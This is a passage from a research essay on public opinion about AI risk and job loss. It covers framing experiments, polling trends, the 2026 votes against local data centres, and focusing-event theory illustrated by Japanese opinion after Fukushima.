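Menon and Zhang varied how far in the future the harm was, but not how quickly it would unfold. Someone who read "2060" could have imagined employment collapsing within months of that date, and someone who read "2026" could have imagined layoffs that started then and continued for decades. The experiment therefore did not test whether people respond differently to slow and sudden harm. It is evidence against the idea that near harms persuade people simply because they are near.

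### Three speeches by an imaginary politician

A much larger experiment did change what people wanted from politicians, at least for a few minutes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

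- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said that the future was uncertain, and promised to do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so weak effects are unlikely to be due to participants skipping it.

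Many people were already worried. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% thought politicians should intervene. The statements changed some of the answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Compared with reading nothing | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
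| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

An increase of 6.7 points would be worth having in a campaign, but "politicians should intervene" is not a specific policy. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three statements slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Oddly, praise for AI had the same effect as a warning, possibly because reading any statement made people think about the subject and then tick more boxes. Which statement people read made more difference when the policy closely matched it. For example, people who had read the pessimistic statement were more likely to want a tax on robots than people who had read the optimistic one.

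The researchers also created three real petitions on Change.org, one for each statement. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which may have discouraged some people from signing. Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust studies that ask people what they would do.

The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". This is true of the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaigner for regulation would use, made more people want the government to act but had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

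About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy. This is the best direct evidence that the effects of AI messages fade, but a small effect could have lasted. If people from each group were equally likely to return, the follow-up included about 865 people from the control group and 694 who had read the pessimistic statement, which would make the standard error of the difference about 2.4 points. The survey would probably have detected an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed one half that size. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and either could have made people forget a paragraph about robots.

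### Why AI had not divided the parties

Battiston and colleagues asked why AI had not become a polarising issue, although most voters were worried and wanted the government to act. Their main explanation is that the statements drew people towards the middle. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. Parties look for issues that divide voters, so they gain little from an issue on which speeches soften people's views.

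Battiston and colleagues add that nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so parties do not know which voters to appeal to. Populist parties have little reason to take an extreme position when the public is fairly moderate. Mainstream parties usually respond to economic shocks with redistribution or regulation, but warnings about AI do little to increase voters' support for either. They also cite Borwein and colleagues, who found that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation than when it is offshoring.

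The movement towards the middle may have a simpler cause, which is that a one-sided text mostly affects people who disagree with it, whatever the subject. Somebody who already expects AI to destroy jobs learns little from a politician who says so, and probably already wanted intervention. To show that AI is unusual, researchers would need to run the same experiment on an issue such as immigration and find that speeches reinforce people's existing views.

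The imaginary politician also had no party. Many voters adopt the positions of leaders they like and reject those of leaders they dislike, which is one of the main ways an issue becomes polarised. The experiment excluded this effect, and the same speech by a well-known president might have divided people. The results may therefore explain why AI had not divided voters by late 2024, but they are weak evidence that it never will.

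### Two experiments that did change opinions

Longer, one-sided texts have had clearer effects. In May 2024, researchers asked Americans to read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other described dangers in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

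On a 7-point scale, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative and increased the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article about benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive but did not reduce support for regulation.

These effects may be somewhat too large or too small, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience or interest as well as in what they read.

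Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar test with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could save energy and help monitor the environment, and others read about the electricity it uses and the resulting emissions. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4.

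Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising by 5.4 points after the negative texts and falling by 4.2 points after the positive ones. The abstract reports both changes as findings, but the fall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

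The two experiments agree surprisingly well if we express the effects of the negative texts as a share of each scale's full length:

| Effect of a text about AI's harms | On beliefs | On support for regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News article on many risks (range of 6) | 0.80 / 6 ≈ 13% | 0.21 / 6 ≈ 3.5% |
| Text on energy use (range of 200) | 29.4 / 200 ≈ 15% | 5.4 / 200 ≈ 2.7% |

In both cases, beliefs moved about four or five times as far as support for regulation. Sceptics therefore have a good case that framing does little to change support for policy, but they are wrong if they mean that texts do not affect people at all.

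The largest change in policy views was in support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling systems, which the positive texts raised by 15.4 points, more than three times as much as they lowered support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues point out that these texts were partly about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidy was for. As with the robot tax, people seem to change their minds more about a policy when the message is about the problem it addresses, so asking about retraining after a general warning about AI may be an unfairly hard test of framing.

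Support for regulation may also have little room to rise. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it surveyed in December 2025, including China, India and the United States. According to Karger and Kuusela (2026), the American public supports worker retraining and broader measures such as a job guarantee and a universal basic income. A message cannot win over people who already support a measure, although it might make them care more about it.

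A single sentence changes opinion even less than an article does. In an experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for AI was 59% after a sentence about social progress and 55% after one that mentioned dangers and the possible end of humanity. Pictures of menacing robots from films had no effect.

### Why effects fade or cancel out

Political scientists often treat an opinion as a weighted average of the considerations that come to mind. Suppose somebody thinking about AI regulation has two considerations. Safety counts in its favour (+2) and the cost to innovation counts against it (−1). If both get equal weight, the person's opinion is

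0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5,

which is mild support. A text about dangerous AI might raise the weight of safety to 0.8 and lower the weight of innovation to 0.2. The opinion becomes

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4.

The reader has not learned anything new and is just thinking more about safety. After the reader spends a week thinking about other things, the weights may return to 0.5, which would end the effect. The effect will also disappear if the reader sees an equally good article about innovation straight afterwards.

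In real debates, people usually hear from both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing messages about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They found that competition changed the effects of framing but did not eliminate them. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, so a weak reply did not necessarily cancel a strong message.

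Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that competing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A campaign could therefore lose support it had gained earlier if the other side spoke last.

Some people hold on to their first impression instead. Chong and Druckman found in *Counter-Framing Effects* that people who were motivated to form a strong opinion after the initial message tended to defend it against the reply. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants choose what to read about health care policy, as people do outside experiments, and found that they likewise stuck to the opinion they had formed after the first message and rejected later messages. Experiments in which everyone has to read the same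 texts may therefore exaggerate how quickly opinions fade.

How long a text's effect lasts also depends on whether it teaches people something. Battiston and colleagues cite the economist Stefanie Stantcheva's observation that the effects of reminders fade faster than those of new information. In 2018, Alexander Coppock and two colleagues found that newspaper opinion pieces, which give facts and reasons, still had a clear effect on readers' views a month later. Most people already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a warning about jobs may work mainly as a reminder. Gradual loss of control is a less familiar idea, and people who understand the argument might remember it for longer, though nobody has tested this.

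Campaigns can matter even if messages on the two sides cancel out, because a side that stopped campaigning would lose ground. The balanced statement in Battiston's experiment also suggests that warnings have an advantage. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, while the midpoint between the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements is about 2 points. But the politician in the balanced statement also promised two kinds of intervention, which may be why more people wanted politicians to intervene.

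### Whether longer exposure does more

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes reading. Someone who hears about AI for years, loses work to it or discusses it with friends might change their mind more deeply, and an experiment in which people read one paragraph would not reveal this.

The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives some idea of how much an hour of discussion can change people's views of AI risk. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose further, partly because people had to choose between broad ranges, such as 40–60% and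 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range before and after.

The average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 10 among those moderately familiar with it, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Most of the public is closer to the first group, which could encourage campaigners, but that group had only 15 people in it, and the audience was self-selected.

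The surveys had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. The second survey came right after the event, so any change could have faded as quickly as it did in Battiston's experiment. Nobody asked the respondents about a particular law, although more of them strongly agreed after the event that reducing the risk should be a global priority (85%, up from 73%).

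A randomised experiment gives better evidence on deeper engagement, although it was not about AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives under a possible future while an AI system suggested text. Other participants read a short vignette or wrote about something unrelated. One version was about science funding and another was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks.

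Writing the story made the risk feel closer than the vignette did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one version and 0.38 in the other. But compared with the vignette, the story moved policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Feeling close to a risk evidently isn't enough to change what people want done about it. Perhaps people had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellite security, which few of them would have considered before. If so, deeper engagement might affect support for unfamiliar AI policies, such as mandatory incident reporting, more than support for a basic income.

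The results also support the sceptics' view that short texts do little to change policy attitudes. Subtracting the story's advantage over the vignette from its advantage over unrelated writing gives the approximate effect of the vignette alone. By this estimate, the vignette made the risks feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations, but moved policy attitudes by only 0.13 for satellites and −0.06 for science funding.

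Using AI or watching it work may affect people differently from reading about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of their 1,041 British participants direct experience of generative AI. These participants felt no more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Battiston and colleagues describe another experiment, which they attribute to Anelli and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Both results suggest that a demonstration can change policy views when a forecast does not, and the British result suggests this can happen without making people feel more at risk.

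None of these studies followed people through months of news, arguments and changes at work. American opinion shifted a great deal between Menon and Zhang's 2024 survey and the polls of September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that beliefs about automation are "stubborn". But during that time people used better AI systems, read about accidents and heard warnings from company leaders, and polls cannot show how much each of these contributed to the shift.

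## Whether worry about AI becomes a political priority

Americans have become more worried about AI, but few rank it among the country's most important problems. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

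Expecting extinction seems to make little difference to how people rank AI. About 2% of voters (27 − 25) expected extinction and put AI in their top two, which is about 7% of the 27% who expected it. Another 4% put AI in their top two without expecting extinction, which is about 5% of the remaining 73%. Rounding could make the true gap a few points larger or remove it. Either way, most voters who put AI in their top two did not expect extinction.

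The other believers may still care about the risk. They could choose only two issues, and someone who expects extinction in two hundred years can reasonably give priority to more immediate concerns, such as rent.

### Why a belief might not become a priority

Some people may call extinction "likely" in a survey without believing it in a way that affects what else they think or do. If so, many should also say they fear dangers that hardly anyone takes seriously. YouGov found some evidence of this in April 2023, when it asked 1,000 Americans about nine ways humanity might end. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were concerned about extinction through nuclear weapons, which makes little sense if people have settled views. Still, far more people were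 concerned about AI (46%) than about aliens, so the answers are not meaningless.

Other voters may be sincerely worried about AI but feel helpless. Someone who thinks no election will restrain AI companies has little reason to vote on the issue, but might act if they were offered a decision they could influence. A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough. But such distrust of leaders could also make people angry enough to vote on AI.

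Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results together, think the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affect their own lives. They point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This is only indirect support, since most voters work in neither industry and may just have read about layoffs there. If they are right, AI should become a priority where it visibly changes people's jobs, towns or bills.

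All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different advice. Campaigners would need more convincing evidence to overcome disbelief and an achievable goal to overcome helplessness. If the problem is a lack of personal contact, they would do better to find a harm people can see for themselves.

### Fear of extinction and fear of job loss since 2023

It is hard to check whether fear of AI has risen steadily with the enormous improvements in AI after 2023 because, as Our World in Data notes, few surveys have repeated the same question over several years. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

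| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| February–March 2026 (about "a technology", not AI) | 41% |

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults about extinction by AI after two other questions about AI, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Following criticism, it ran another poll within days. This one asked about extinction before the question that mentioned risks, listed AI among other threats, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was the same, which is some evidence that the answers are not just a product of the wording.

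When YouGov repeated the original question in November 2023, concern had hardly changed. A year later it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. In YouGov's polls it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If March's was the same, the margin for the difference is 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise is only just outside it. The early 2026 figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because YouGov asked that time whether any technology might end humanity.

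YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If parties look for issues that divide voters, as Battiston and colleagues argue, this split could give Democrats a reason to campaign on AI. It could also reduce support for the issue on the right.

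Expectations of job loss have risen more consistently. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's figures, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) includes a similar question with a shorter time frame.

| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | Earlier | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (no time frame) | 56% (2025) | 70% |
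| McClain and Park (within 20 years) | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| Gallup (within 10 years) | 73% (2025) | 79% |

As in other surveys, far fewer people feared for their own jobs. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, from March 2026, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Only 10% were very concerned. People who expect others to be laid off may see layoffs much as they see extinction, as a bad thing that does not yet affect them.

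Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, the same share as in 2023. But over that period the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults vote less than older people, so this shift may have weakened the influence of concern about AI on elections.

Most Americans already expect AI to cause job loss, which is a near-term harm, yet AI was a priority for only 6% in The Argument's poll. Being near-term and widely expected is evidently not enough to make a harm a political priority.

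### What changed in four months of 2026

Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, grew much faster than general worry about AI. The best evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports surveys of 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 who took part both times.

| | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change between surveys (95% interval) | Change among the same people (95% interval) |
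| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

A survey that returns to the same people is called a panel, and it is better evidence of change than two separate polls. With separate polls, part of any difference comes from who happened to answer. For example, the later poll might by chance include more people who live near a proposed data centre. A panel compares each person with themselves, so lasting differences between people cancel out. If each survey has a standard error of s, and people's two answers have a correlation of r, then the standard error of the change is

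s × √(2 × (1 − r)).

For two separate polls, r is zero, which gives 1.41s. For the data-centre question, r was 0.55, which gives 0.95s, about a third less. The actual interval shrank by only about a quarter, perhaps because the correlation is for the full five-point scale and not just for whether people were opposed.

The panel therefore makes it very likely that many individuals turned against local data centres, but it does not show why. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits in New York and Texas, either of which could have influenced people. Taking part in the first survey may also have made some respondents pay more attention to the subject.

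The centre describes demand for regulation as unchanged, which is slightly too strong, because the panel data are consistent with a rise of up to about 7 points. But demand for regulation clearly rose less than opposition to data centres, and not just because it started higher. The rise in opposition equals 23% of the people who were not opposed at first (11.8/51.1), while the rise in demand for regulation equals 7% of those who had not already wanted more (2.5/34.6).

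The increase was similar in both parties, at 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Attitudes to AI itself do not explain it very well either. People who never used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country (54% against 29%), but only slightly more likely to oppose a data centre nearby (64% against 60%).

Seb Wride of the polling company Public First disagrees. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), he says that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general, and that data centres are the front line of "an otherwise intangible argument" about how fast to move. The panel does not support the claim that concern is growing, at least up to mid-July. But data centres might have given people who were already uneasy about AI something concrete to object to. To test this, researchers could check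 whether people who disliked AI in the spring were more likely than others to turn against data centres by the summer.

Dread of a disaster seems a poor explanation for the opposition to AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in March in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area. Far fewer opposed a nuclear power plant, a typical dread risk.

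### Forty-seven votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Lundry (2026) counts 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*, including 21 in Ohio. CNBC counted 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). By Lundry's count, the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 and received 73% of about 260,000 votes.

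In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four, with about 80% voting against them.

These towns were not typical of America, since votes are usually held where people are already angry. But national exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 62% of Republicans in the CBS poll.

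The size of the victory depended on what the measure was about:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule of procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

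The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required large data centres that wanted a tax break to post a bond first, and it passed with 87%. The side favouring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the average for procedural rules rises to 57%, still well below the average for the other measures. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture, and that the vote is close when they have to approve a procedure. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only five procedural measures in different towns, and some voters may not have realised that the rules had anything to do with data centres.

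These results help separate the effects of helplessness from those of a lack of personal contact. Every measure gave people a vote, so having a vote cannot explain why some measures did so much better than others. The advisory measures did best even though they were not binding, and the people of Wilmington voted against a project that was apparently no longer going ahead. A visible target seems to have mattered more than the power to change the outcome. But collecting signatures takes more effort than filling in one more line on a ballot, and Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures were started by citizens rather than officials, presumably because those citizens thought they could win.

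### Why people voted against them

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centres concern money and local control. In an OpenAI-funded TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters nationwide, the leading worry about data centres was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%), according to Lundry. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 72% of opponents said electricity costs were part of the reason, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so opponents could not choose a more general fear of AI.

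Many voters also resented being ignored. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who mentioned the facilities. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". Mahoney connects the votes to a longer campaign by Black environmental groups for a say over polluting industry in their neighbourhoods.

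The votes broadly support the case that Trippenbach and colleagues made for familiar harms, but people mobilised over nearby data centres rather than job loss or harm to children. One reason may be that a worker can respond to the threat of job loss by retraining, whereas nobody can deal with a nearby data centre on their own. A council has to approve the site, and neighbours can organise against it.

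### How much AI mattered in the election

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lundry thinks the election was really about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see and vote against.

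An experiment by TrueDot helps to explain the disagreement. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of that whole half, 33% said that data centres had influenced them. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, the 24-point gap cannot plausibly be chance. If the direct question inflated NBC's 56% by the same proportion, the corrected figure would be about 32% (56 × 33/57), though NBC's question was not identical to TrueDot's.

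Even the 56% is well below the figures for other issues in NBC's poll, where 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centres, which ranked 14th of 15. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but polls it did not fund show the same order. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first in Gallup's October survey. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. In April, only 6% of the senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top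 three issues.

An issue can affect politicians even if it isn't one of voters' top priorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported data centres in their area, while 8% liked such officials. When opinion is that lopsided, a politician gains little by defending data centres, even if few people base their vote on the issue.

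According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. Their victories are weak evidence that the issue won votes, because Democrats also did well for other reasons. In the survey by Kiley and colleagues, President Trump's approval was down to 30% and Democrats led by 8 points in the race for the House. A fairer test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar places who did not.

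### What the votes do about alignment risk

The measures restrict where companies can build data centres and how much power a site may use. They do not require anyone to test an AI system for unintended aims, report an accident or keep a working off switch. A company that can't build in Wilmington can train the same model somewhere else. The winning candidates made similar promises. Ruddock reports that James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres, and that Gina Hinojosa, the new governor, called for a pause on new ones until the legislature could restrict them.

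If enough places refuse data centers, computing power could become scarcer and AI development could slow, which might give researchers more time to work on alignment. But companies would probably first look for more welcoming towns, or look abroad, where American regulators would have less influence over them.

If voters mainly object to their electricity bills, a developer might also be able to buy off much of the opposition by offering to pay for its own power supply and lower everyone else's rates. Pollsters could test this by asking people about a data centre that was guaranteed not to raise their bills or use their water. Opposition should fall sharply if Lundry is right about voters' motives, but most of it should remain if Wride is right. In that case, campaigners for AI safety would have found a large group who may be willing to listen to them.

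## Whether a shocking event produces lasting support

Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot" to persuade the public better than any message could. A warning shot is a disaster or near-disaster that reveals the danger while there is still time to act. Researchers can't check this with message tests, because participants only read about the harm. But political scientists have studied how real disasters affect public opinion and law, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers a small first test for AI.

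### How a disaster can change a law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the standard definition, which Thomas Birkland gave in 1997. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody knows in advance how much attention one will get.

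In a typical focusing event, journalists report a disaster and ask who failed to prevent it. Groups that already wanted a new law say the disaster proves them right. Legislators who had ignored the problem now have to discuss it, and for a short time a stalled bill can pass. For example, the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

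A shocking event often does not lead to a new law. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, and DeLeo and colleagues think this is partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) calls his original theory "rather mechanistic" and argues that a big event becomes a symbol that each side can interpret to suit its goals. Opponents of a new law also have an incentive to delay it until the public is less alarmed and has begun to think about the cost.

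Slow problems can also get legislators' attention, usually through statistics that steadily worsen. In the outbreak DeLeo and colleagues studied, bird flu never infected more than about 120 people a year, but mentions of emerging diseases in Congress rose by roughly a third for about every eight additional cases in a quarter. Because the threat grew slowly, officials had time to prepare for a pandemic that had not happened. By contrast, the eleven laws Congress passed in the first months of COVID-19 paid for things like testing, sick leave and small-business loans, and none tried to prevent the next pandemic. This comparison covers only a few diseases, but it gives reason to doubt that sudden harm always produces better laws.

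### How attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. In a 1972 article, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, he divided the life of a typical problem into five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event or some other cause alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
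3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They get discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and another problem attracts their attention.
5. The problem gets occasional attention, but programmes that began in the second stage usually survive.

Downs expected this cycle when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and when the problem is no longer exciting. Job loss from AI could easily meet all three conditions. A minority of workers would lose their jobs, companies and their customers would benefit, and layoffs would stop being exciting news after many rounds.

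The fifth stage is more encouraging. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood concluded that governments do not go back to ignoring a problem.

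The 66% is probably too high, because the "1930s" in the data cover less than seven years and the "1970s" run until mid-1982. In transport, the average rose from about 20 changes per decade before the 1960s to 22 afterwards, but the yearly rate fell from 2.2 to 1.8. Welfare is a better example, because its yearly rate still roughly doubled. New agencies often outlive public interest, but this seems to vary a lot between policy areas.

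### Fukushima and Japanese opinion

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to melt down. Japan then shut all 54 of its reactors, according to DW. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has asked people every year since 2013 whether idle reactors should restart. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* gives the results up to 2023, and Sputnik's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) gives the latest.

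| Asahi Shimbun poll | For restarts | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 to 2021 | About 30% | 50–60% |
| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

Opposition lasted about ten years after the accident, far longer than any framing effect in the experiments on AI messages. This is consistent with Downs's cycle, which describes attention. Many Japanese people may have stopped thinking about nuclear power by 2015 but still opposed it when polled.

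Opinion shifted when energy became expensive. In the February 2023 poll, 81% said rising energy costs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their lives harder. Energy Central reports that polls by another newspaper, Nikkei, found support for restarts rose from 44% in September 2021 to 53% in March 2022. Nikkei asked about restarting reactors "if safety can be ensured", which may be why its figures were higher than Asahi's. The Japanese public seems to have reached Downs's third stage, in which people notice the cost, only after a second shock made it obvious.

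The change was also limited. Jeong reports in *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'* that 58% still opposed building new reactors in August 2022, while 34% were in favour. Support for restarts has not kept rising. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports 45% for and 26% against, slightly less support than in the agency's July 2022 poll. Almost 30% had no opinion, which suggests many people no longer care much either way.

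Policy returned to nuclear power more slowly than public opinion did. Japan introduced stricter safety rules in 2013, and only 15 reactors have since met them and restarted, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Nuclear News' *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government now puts nuclear power at the centre of its energy plans. But her government still has to work with the 2013 rules, and utilities are dismantling 21 of the older reactors.

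### The same accident in Germany

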